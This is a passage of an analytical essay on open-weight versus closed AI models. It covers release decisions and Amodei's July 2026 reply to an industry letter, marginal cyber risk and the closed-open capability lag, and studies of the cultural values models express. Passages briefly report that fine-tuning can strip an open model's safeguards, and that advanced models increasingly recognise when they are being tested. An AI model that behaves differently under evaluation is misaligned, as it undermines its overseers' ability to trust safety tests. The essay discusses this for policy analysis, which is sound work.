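Siegel also argues that society doesn't classify physics merely because someone might misuse a result. But governments do classify some physics. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

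*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses this case to introduce a general problem. Several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it if they judge that it would do more good than harm. The step then happens too often, because the most optimistic person can take it even if all the others decide against it.

Suppose that releasing a certain model would do net harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer able to release it makes an honest estimate of that value, with a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases the model if its estimate is above zero, which happens with probability p = 0.16. If there are N developers and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one releases the model is

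P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This gives 16 per cent for one developer, 50 per cent for four and 82 per cent for ten. None of the developers in the model is selfish or biased, but one that expects to profit from releasing would be more likely to overestimate the benefits.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They might share their evidence, set a higher threshold for acting, or defer to a law or a vote. With five developers, the chance of a wrongful release is 58 per cent if each acts alone and 3 per cent if they follow a majority vote.

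Those figures assume that developers make independent errors. But developers read the same research and run similar safety tests, so a flaw in a shared test could mislead all of them. The chance of release would then be closer to 16 per cent, but a vote would do little to reduce it. The curse also weakens once a model with a given capability is available, because releasing a second one makes less difference.

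*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up an objection from history. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Bostrom and colleagues admit that this is embarrassing, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, that humanity may have been lucky, or that earlier scholars were so deferential that the curse pushed them towards the right amount of independence.

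Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War raises a harder question about who should vote. Most officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted to keep them secret, while the public that wanted to read them had no access and so no vote. A vote among AI developers would similarly exclude both the communities that want open models and the people those models might harm. National laws don't fully solve the problem either, because the country most optimistic about release can still allow it. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so an American rule would leave much of the supply untouched.

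### Small gains for many, large losses for a few

Suppose a release is worth $2 to each of a million users, while 30 other people suffer harm that each would have paid $50,000 to avoid. The benefits total $2 million and the harm $1.5 million, so by a simple sum the release does more good than harm. But the 30 people harmed get none of the benefits, and they were not asked whether they accepted the harm.

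People altered photographs long before AI, but Kapoor and colleagues explain that open image models let people without editing skills make sexual deepfakes. Someone can fine-tune a model to produce sexual images of a particular woman and share it, and others can then make as many images as they like. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop. The woman did not consent to the images or to the release that made them easy to produce.

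Bottom-up alignment doesn't protect her, since those who make deepfakes may form a community with norms of its own, and she isn't a member.

Closing the next model would do little for someone targeted with abusive AI-generated images, because people already have the older models. Kapoor and colleagues consider it more practical to act against models made specifically for such images and against the platforms that spread them. Keeping models closed also affects people who weren't consulted, such as patients whose language or customs no commercial developer serves. Their loss is real, but many people would think it worse to expose someone to abuse than to leave someone without a useful product.

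### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The two sides argued publicly in July 2026. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, counted roughly 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported that the number had reached 235 by 2 August.

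The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since one breach or hidden fault could affect everyone who depends on a provider. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that exposed many computers at once because they used similar processors. The signatories also argue that outsiders who can examine a model will find weaknesses and build better safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software.

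Outside researchers do need weights for some safety work, and AISI uses open models in its own. But the comparison with software is only partly right, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer can read and replace faulty code. Kapoor and colleagues note that tracing a bias to its origin also requires the training data. James Landay makes a related case for fully open-source models in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

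When programmers fix a security hole in a web browser, people install the new version to protect themselves. When a developer improves an open model's refusals, the people who would have to install the new version are those who want to misuse the model, and they have no reason to. Outside scrutiny therefore helps more with faults that hurt a model's own users, such as bad medical answers, than with deliberate misuse.

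In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, and he thinks open weights make no difference to that danger. His second concern is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may be riskier here, because developers can't easily apply guardrails, monitor use or withdraw the weights. But he doubts that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

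He asked for three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on huge numbers of a rival's outputs.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release. Less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

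Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases, and wants tests to settle both questions.

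Amodei doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails mandatory testing. A closed developer might add filters and try again, but an open developer might have no remedy if other people can remove the model's safeguards. The testing requirement could then amount to a ban on that model. Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten) that Amodei's praise for harmless open models leaves readers to draw this conclusion, since the industry expects open models to acquire dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

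Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* it reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, among them the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal. The potential losses are large. The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to Chinese open models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

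The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* also examines the signatories' interests. Nvidia sells chips, and many small AI builders need chips in more places than a few large ones do. Meta can give models away to undercut its rivals because it earns its money from advertising. OpenAI signed a letter that defends distillation after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. The editorial also notes that Amodei's three measures favour companies that already have computing power. Artzi (2026) concludes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate. Self-interest is a reason to check both sides' factual claims, but it doesn't show which are false.

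### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Amodei and the signatories disagree most clearly about who gains from broad access. The signatories think defenders need models as capable as the attackers' so that they can find and fix weaknesses first. Amodei gives biology as a counterexample. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defenders would need years to develop, make and distribute protection.

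The argument for keeping models closed to prevent biological attacks depends on how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for an attack. They added that information may not be the main obstacle. Those results apply to the models of that time, and a model that could guide someone through failed laboratory work would remove an obstacle other than finding information.

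In cybersecurity, the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to repairing them. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. A scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects then confirmed 1,587 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported an estimated 530 of them to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, who had patched only 75 by 22 May, according to Aspen Digital. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Some probably had little time to respond, so the low proportion doesn't mean that most flaws will stay open. But while repairs lag behind discovery, giving more people a tool for finding flaws may help attackers sooner than defenders.

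When programmers publish a fix for open-source software, attackers can use it to work out the flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases.

But a working exploit doesn't necessarily cause much damage. In the autumn of 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open model in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" is the right word. He points out that an attacker with the Firefox exploit would still have to build a website and get people to visit it. He expects the software industry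 to make an expensive adjustment more than he expects it to collapse.

Alexander gives a political reason for waiting. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and governments to react strongly to the first small disaster. He thinks society can wait until after an attack to respond to hacking, and probably to bioterrorism, but he doesn't say the same of an attempted takeover by a superintelligent AI. He admits that attacks may be so rare, and progress so fast, that no small disaster comes first. Even if one does, a ban could stop stronger releases, but people would keep the weights that caused the disaster.

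### Concentration of power

If only a few companies have the best AI, they can decide which businesses, researchers and public bodies may use it, and on what terms. A government with authority over those companies can decide for them. The more a society relies on AI for work, medicine and administration, the more people stand to lose by offending its suppliers. People without comparable models would find abuses harder to detect and resist, and the companies or officials in charge could use their advantage to stay in power. On this argument, closing models to prevent one catastrophe makes another more likely, and that one may also be irreversible. According to a Chatham House essay, concentration of power is a fundamental AI risk that people can reduce only by decentralising access to the technology and its use.

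This argument depends little on whether the companies mean well. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes many leaders of the top AI companies as thoughtful people, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". He fears that an institution that controls access to a technology will come to feel entitled to govern it. Governments can misuse the same control. In 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* presents open models as a safeguard against such interference.

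Elizabeth Seger makes a case for openness that takes its risks seriously. She led the work on *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which also looked at other ways to achieve the aims of open source. Kapoor and colleagues cite it among works arguing that available weights would help malicious people. Yet Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, along with treating the technology as a public good. Asked about this dilemma in an interview with the Carnegie Council, she said that the term "AI" covers too many kinds of technology. Her position therefore allows someone to favour openness in general and still oppose the release of a particular dangerous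 model.

Amodei's main fear is also concentrated power, though in the hands of authoritarian states. Open American models wouldn't stop such a state from training a stronger one in secret, and they don't make ordinary users equal to the companies. An open model that trails the newest systems by some months lets a health service keep working if its provider cuts it off, but a newspaper or a small country that relied on it would still be weaker than a company with the newest systems. Open weights are therefore better at protecting people's access to AI than at preventing a state or company from dominating. As Widder and colleagues point out, large firms also keep the data and computing power. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, the effect of openness on market power is more uncertain than either side admits.

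### Marginal risk as a procedure

People who fear misuse and people who fear concentrated power can at least agree on what to measure. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating how much risk an open release adds. An analyst applies them to one threat at a time, because "cyber risk" or "biological risk" covers too many different activities. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies could still be right, but they couldn't establish by themselves that open models had increased the danger.

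In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues analyzed the automated search for software vulnerabilities. The table compares their conclusions with 2026 evidence from AISI, Aspen Digital and Epoch AI.

| Step | Answer in 2024 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws | Models can also carry out many steps of an attack on a simulated network |
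| 2. Establish the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | Closed models can find and exploit flaws by themselves |
| 3. Establish the existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for people who report flaws, and defenders' own searches | The same defences, but maintainers can't keep up with repairs |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Leading open models match closed ones from a few months earlier, and their refusals hardly hindered AISI's tests |
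| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk | Defenders can use models too, and know their own systems better | Companies use closed models to find flaws early, and published serious vulnerabilities passed three times the earlier monthly record in June |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, and better models don't greatly shift the balance | Defenders' lead is short, and the balance may be shifting |

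Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion no longer follows, because the fourth answer has changed and both assumptions in the last row are in doubt. The table doesn't give a new level of risk, because that also depends on what attackers achieve with open models and how often they choose them over closed ones.

The result also depends on whether the analyst compares safeguards as well as capabilities. GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open model, was about as capable as some closed models, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models did. An analyst who compared only capabilities would find little added risk and could miss the risk from weaker safeguards.

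A comparison made on release day can also become outdated. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that people may later fine-tune a model and weaken its protections, and that advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. It recommends that developers set out in advance when they must repeat the evaluation. Small increases in risk can also compound. If each release lets attackers do 5 per cent more than the previous one, every release looks minor, but twelve of them add about 80 per cent (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80).

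Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that their procedure can determine whether a model should be released. It doesn't compare the risk with the benefits or with the downsides of withholding the model, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### What a delay buys

Closed release may be worthwhile even if open models later catch up, because it gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time". In AISI's tests, leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months in general capability since January 2026.

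Suppose open models trail closed ones by five months, and defenders start work when the closed model appears and progress at a steady rate. If the work takes D months, they will have finished 5/D of it when an open model with the same capability arrives, or all of it if D is five or less. The defence times below are illustrative.

| Time needed for the defence | Share complete after five months | Months without full protection |
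|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 0 |
| 6 months | 83% | 1 |
| 12 months | 42% | 7 |
| 24 months | 21% | 19 |

The five-month delay is long enough for a three-month programme of software repairs, but it covers less than half of a defence that takes a year. A four-month delay would cover a third of that year, and a seven-month delay would cover 58 per cent. Delay therefore helps most where defenders can act quickly, and the biological case that worries Amodei most is where it helps least.

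Protection doesn't always grow in proportion to the work done. A company that repairs its worst flaws first may be fairly safe halfway through, while a half-developed vaccine protects nobody. The calculation also assumes that defenders have access to the closed model from the first day. A large software company may have it, but a small hospital probably doesn't. Attackers might steal the closed model or get around its safeguards before the five months are over. Better models also keep arriving, so defenders may have to start work on a new threat before they have dealt with the previous one.

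The decision to keep a model closed also explains only part of the gap. Open developers trail partly because they have fewer chips, and some catch up faster by distilling closed models. If a Chinese company already publishes the best open model, a rule that stops an American company from publishing a weaker one gives defenders no extra time. Keeping a model closed also delays its benefits. A health service that could have adapted a better model for its patients has to wait the same five months, which is too long for some patients.

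## Measurements of whose values models express, and experiments in changing them

A health service has reason to adapt a model only if existing models give its patients bad answers. That depends on how much people in different places disagree about what a good answer is, and on whose opinions the models express by default. Researchers have measured both, often by giving models the questionnaires that social scientists give to people.

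### Surveys as yardsticks

Much of this research uses the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of adults in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and trust. It also asks whether various acts are ever justifiable, and *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) lists euthanasia among them. The health service could therefore compare a model's answer about euthanasia with the answers people in its country gave.

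In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for the whole survey. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. For each nation, they calculated how closely GPT's answers followed the human averages. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between that distance and GPT's fit was −0.70, so GPT tended to fit a nation worse the further its culture was from that of the United States. Cultural distance accounts statistically for about half of the variation in fit. GPT came closest to the United States and Uruguay, and was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

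Culture may not fully explain why GPT's answers fit some countries better than others. Fit also rose with national income and the United Nations' Human Development Index (a correlation of 0.85 for each), and with the share of people who use the internet (0.69). People in rich, well-connected countries write much of the text that developers train on. On some combinations of questions, GPT answered unlike any nation, so even Americans did not get a model that fully shared their views.

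Researchers have found the same Western lean in later models. Tao, Viberg and colleagues examined five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), and all five expressed values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer as a "typical person" and got answers like those of Catholic European countries. Atari's team has since repeated its analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that language alone does not explain the bias.

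A model can also write a language well without expressing its speakers' values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared models' answers with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Among Google's open-weight Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched local opinion better. OpenAI's models and the fully open OLMo models showed no consistent relationship between the two. The health service therefore can't choose a model just by testing how well it writes the local language.

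Survey answers are weaker evidence about how a model should behave. Suppose 70 per cent of the region's residents say that euthanasia is never justifiable. Some of them would still want the model to explain the law accurately when a patient asks, and some of the other 30 per cent would be appalled if the model raised the subject first. The survey asked residents what they believe, and they might answer quite differently if asked what a model should tell a frightened patient. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) points out that the survey represents a country's mainstream views, not all of its views, so a model tuned to the average could disregard a religious minority on the same ward.

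A questionnaire also doesn't test what a model does when it lacks information or when the people affected disagree. For *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 prompts with difficulties of this kind and gave them to four models. They judged that only 13.7 per cent of the 364 answers handled the difficulty properly, for instance by asking for missing context or keeping opposing positions distinct. They designed the prompts to expose such failures, so the figure doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use.

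### What people want a chatbot to write

Researchers can bring a chatbot's behaviour closer to what people want by asking them which of its replies they prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings from 1,500 English speakers from a range of countries, including samples that mirror the British and American censuses. The prompts focus on values and on subjects that divide cultures. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so others can see who disagrees with whom. But recruiting only English speakers probably leaves out many of the people whose values differ most from the models'.

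In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test for Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared replies reflecting different values to 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing. To someone struggling with a loss, for example, one reply might suggest drawing on their faith and another might say that healing takes time. Each participant saw 20 requests in a local language and, for each, chose from two contrasting replies, a balanced one, and a standard reply from Meta's Llama 3.3.

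The analysis uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. In all five countries the average preference was close to the balanced reply, but many people leaned towards each of the four combinations. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 open and closed models. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41 per cent of the human scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

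Part of the difference in spread comes from the method. Each participant saw a third of the requests, while each model answered all of them, so a person's score averages fewer answers and varies more by chance. Chance doesn't explain why the models were to one side of the human average.

Local rules help most when communities have opposite majorities, as A and B did in the earlier example. If every country contains large numbers of people with each of the four combinations of values, a model that follows Brazil's national average will suit many Brazilians badly. They may gain more from a model that each person can adjust.

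Zhang and colleagues also found that the sets of replies developers ask people to choose from often leave out some values. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a set of four contained no reply with traditional values, or none with survival values, so people who preferred such a reply could not choose it. To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four replies that "represent diverse values". On average, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival reply from 30 to 53 per cent.

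The published Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons collected with this method from people in the five countries. A community can use the data to train an open-weight model, and a developer of closed models can use it too.

### Matching the spread of opinion

A model might cover every view and still give some of them far too rarely to meet the standard of distributional pluralism. Suppose 60 per cent of a region's residents want doctors to give a prognosis frankly and 40 per cent want them to break it gradually. One way to measure how far a model is from this is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of proportions:

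TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This is ½(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05 for a base model that splits 55/45 and ½(0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35 for a post-trained model that splits 95/5.

| | Frank | Gradual | Distance from residents | Chance that a random resident agrees with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 60% | 40% | 0 | 52% |
| Base model | 55% | 45% | 0.05 | 51% |
| Post-trained model | 95% | 5% | 0.35 | 59% |

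Both models favour the frank answer, so a test that checked only the likeliest answer would score them equally. The last column shows why post-training might narrow the spread. If a developer rewards a model for agreeing with whoever rates it, the model does best by giving the majority's answer every time. In this example, it would agree with 60 per cent of raters, more than an exact copy of the population would.

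*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* reported in 2024 that post-trained models matched human opinion less well than base models. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) checked this with newer open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They used a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is also zero when two distributions are identical. The table gives their results on questions about global opinions. The last column shows the effect of their training method.

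| Model | Base | After the developer's post-training | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Post-training worsened the fit in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven tests and three models. The exception came from a task about random draws from an urn, which involves no opinions.

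Post-training also made the models worse at adjusting to a particular person. In one test, Sorensen and colleagues showed a model some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and asked it to predict others. Gemma's accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.1 per cent for the base model to 40.4 per cent after post-training. But the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.5 to 22 percentage points, and a model that overconfident may not ask a patient what they believe.

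In Spectrum Tuning, each training example describes a person or a task and then gives a series of answers in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. Early in the series it has little to go on, so it does best by assigning realistic probabilities to the possible answers. It learns to narrow them down as more answers appear. The tuned models fit better than the base models in 10 of 21 cases and worse in one, with no clear difference in the other 10. They generally did worse than ordinary post-trained models on tests of general ability and often ignored instructions about length, which makes the method better suited to simulating a survey than to talking with patients.

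Spectrum Tuning starts from a base model, and Sorensen and colleagues note that closed developers often restrict access to theirs. But the method worked almost as well when they started from post-trained models, which weakens the case for needing open weights. The average distance from the target distributions was the same, 0.069, and the models were only slightly worse at adjusting to individuals. So further training can restore much of the variety that post-training removes. A closed developer could offer this through a fine-tuning service if it were willing to let customers alter the model that much.

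### Experiments in adapting models to groups

In an early experiment of this kind, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on principles that they had drafted and voted on. Compared with a model trained on the company's own principles, it showed less social bias and did about as well at language and mathematics. Nobody outside the company needed the weights, because Anthropic did the training, but the participants also had no power to make it use the result. The forum post *a million authors of alignment* describes such participation as giving people influence over a model but very little ownership of it. Its author suggests that people could treat an open-weight model as a commons and shape its behaviour with their own stories.

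In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues tried a design that needs only some of the weights to be open. Small models trained on text from particular communities comment on a question, and a large general model uses their comments to write its answer. The general model can be closed because it only has to read the comments. A community that feels left out can train and add its own small model without retraining the rest. But the community still depends on the owner of the general model, who can change how that model treats the comments.

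*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how models differ when they are fine-tuned on ratings from different groups. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion weights on ratings from one group at a time, and another model scored the results.

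Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the researchers' scale. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These effects are small, and people within each group disagreed a good deal, so a model trained on "women's values" would misrepresent many women.

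How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for keeping only the majority's verdict and 0.039 for using only the replies on which all raters agreed. The amount of data explains some of this, since raters disagreed about most replies and the unanimous set must have been small. But averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, even though it leaves one value per reply, just as majority voting does. Majority voting therefore seems to discard useful information about how strongly the minority objected. Whoever writes the rule for combining ratings may influence a community's model more than the choice of raters does.

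Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives made the models safer. But training for both low toxicity and emotional awareness reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when training for low toxicity alone. The study defines safety as less toxic text, mostly about gender, so it doesn't show whether plural values make a model more or less likely to help with fraud or weapons.

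Their work relied on open weights. They generated the replies with a model whose makers had removed its safety filtering, so that raters would see bad answers as well as good ones. They then adjusted the seven models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute and that Varshney recommends. A closed provider's service might support this kind of training, but its rules could forbid a dataset full of toxic text.

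*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) looked at much smaller communities. Its test draws on 6,919 Reddit discussion groups, with a written profile of each community's outlook. In one task, a model reads the profile and a post, then picks which of about four replies the community preferred, so guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. The best of 17 models, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 37 per cent for xAI's Grok-4. The closed models of that generation therefore had no advantage at this task. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores may understate what communities can now get.

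Models did worse on smaller communities, which a central developer is least likely to serve. They did better when Lin and Wei gave them real conversations from the community instead of a summary, and anyone can do that in a prompt. When models had to identify a community from its pattern of preferences, though, most did nearly as well without seeing the preferences, so they were probably recognising topics or wording. Votes on Reddit are also an imperfect guide to values, because people vote for jokes and for comments that appear early.

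Running the benchmark didn't require open weights, but Lin and Wei also fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the communities' preferences. On a separate benchmark for predicting individuals' answers to social surveys, the fine-tuned model did better than prompting with a description of each person's demographics.

### Prompting or fine-tuning

If a prompt can give a model a community's values, the community can use a closed model and has little need for the weights. In results so far, fine-tuning has worked better than prompting, but prompting is still of some use.

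Prompts tend to move a model part of the way toward a country's values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* reports that when models were asked to answer as people from a particular country, their answers consistently fell short of that country's actual position and varied much less than those of real respondents. The paper suggests that naming a country makes a model rely on stereotypes, and proposes instead describing many individuals, with values drawn from real survey responses. This method uses only prompts, so it would also work with a closed model.

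Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned the Integrated Values Survey into pairs of better and worse answers for different countries. Training on these pairs brought models closer to the countries' value profiles, with errors up to 27.7 per cent lower than those of strong alternatives. The researchers also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare replies without knowing which model had written them, and these evaluators judged the trained models' replies more representative of their national values. This is better evidence than a match with survey answers, because people from the countries concerned read the replies themselves.

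The choice of method matters less if the data contain no real alternatives. Zhang and colleagues tried prompting and three kinds of training on PRISM, whose replies came from 21 models. All four methods were poor at teaching a model people's preferences for traditional or survival values, because few of the replies expressed those values. All four worked substantially better when the replies were deliberately varied. Bhatia and colleagues found something similar when they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides. A community that fine-tunes a model on replies from an ordinary chatbot may therefore change it little, even with a good deal of work.

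For the health service, this suggests starting with a prompt that includes some real conversations and having clinicians and families judge the answers. If the model keeps reverting to its earlier behavior, the service can then fine-tune it. Only the fine-tuning requires more than an ordinary account with a closed provider.

The fine-tuning experiments of Ali and colleagues and of Lin and Wei used models with at most 14 billion weights, which are far less capable than the leading closed models. A small model might answer a patient in the right tone but still give the wrong morphine dose. The experiments don't show whether a small model with the right values would serve patients better than a much stronger one with a careful prompt.

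### Whether many models mean many views

Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models, both open and closed, and in English nearly all of them leaned toward the same values, although supporters of open release expect a range of models to bring varied values. Asking a single model for four deliberately different replies produced more useful variety than taking ordinary replies from all 21. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found a similar convergence in open-ended tasks such as writing a metaphor, where models from different developers often produced much the same idea in slightly different words.

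This similarity weakens the argument from error correction. If several health services use different models that all tend to offer secular consolation, comparing the models won't reveal that grieving families wanted a prayer. The similarity also limits what people gain from a choice of suppliers alone. A region that replaces a closed model with an unmodified open one becomes less dependent on a company, but its patients may get nearly the same answers.

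The values that models express by default are more alike than the values they are able to express. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have learned about other values but express them only when asked. This is encouraging for communities that adapt models, since they can draw on that knowledge. But their adapted models may become more alike again if many communities rely on the same few models to write training examples or judge answers. The Apertus team had a Qwen model score answers against the Swiss charter, Lin and Wei had GPT-4o write their community profiles, and Ali and colleagues had a smaller version of GPT-4o score their results.

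## Tests of what open models can do and whether their safeguards last

Most of the experiments in adapting models to communities used small models, which are cheap to train. A health service choosing a model for its patients would rather start from the strongest one it can run, so it matters how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. That lag also determines how long defenders have to prepare between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one.

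### How researchers measure the lag

The lag between closed and open models is the time from the release of a closed model to the release of an open model that performs about as well. AISI measured this lag for hacking in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months when it tested open models released between January and September 2025.

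AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which put it just under seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. A model may also stall partway because it can't follow a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill.

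CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines many tests into one score with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model completes the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

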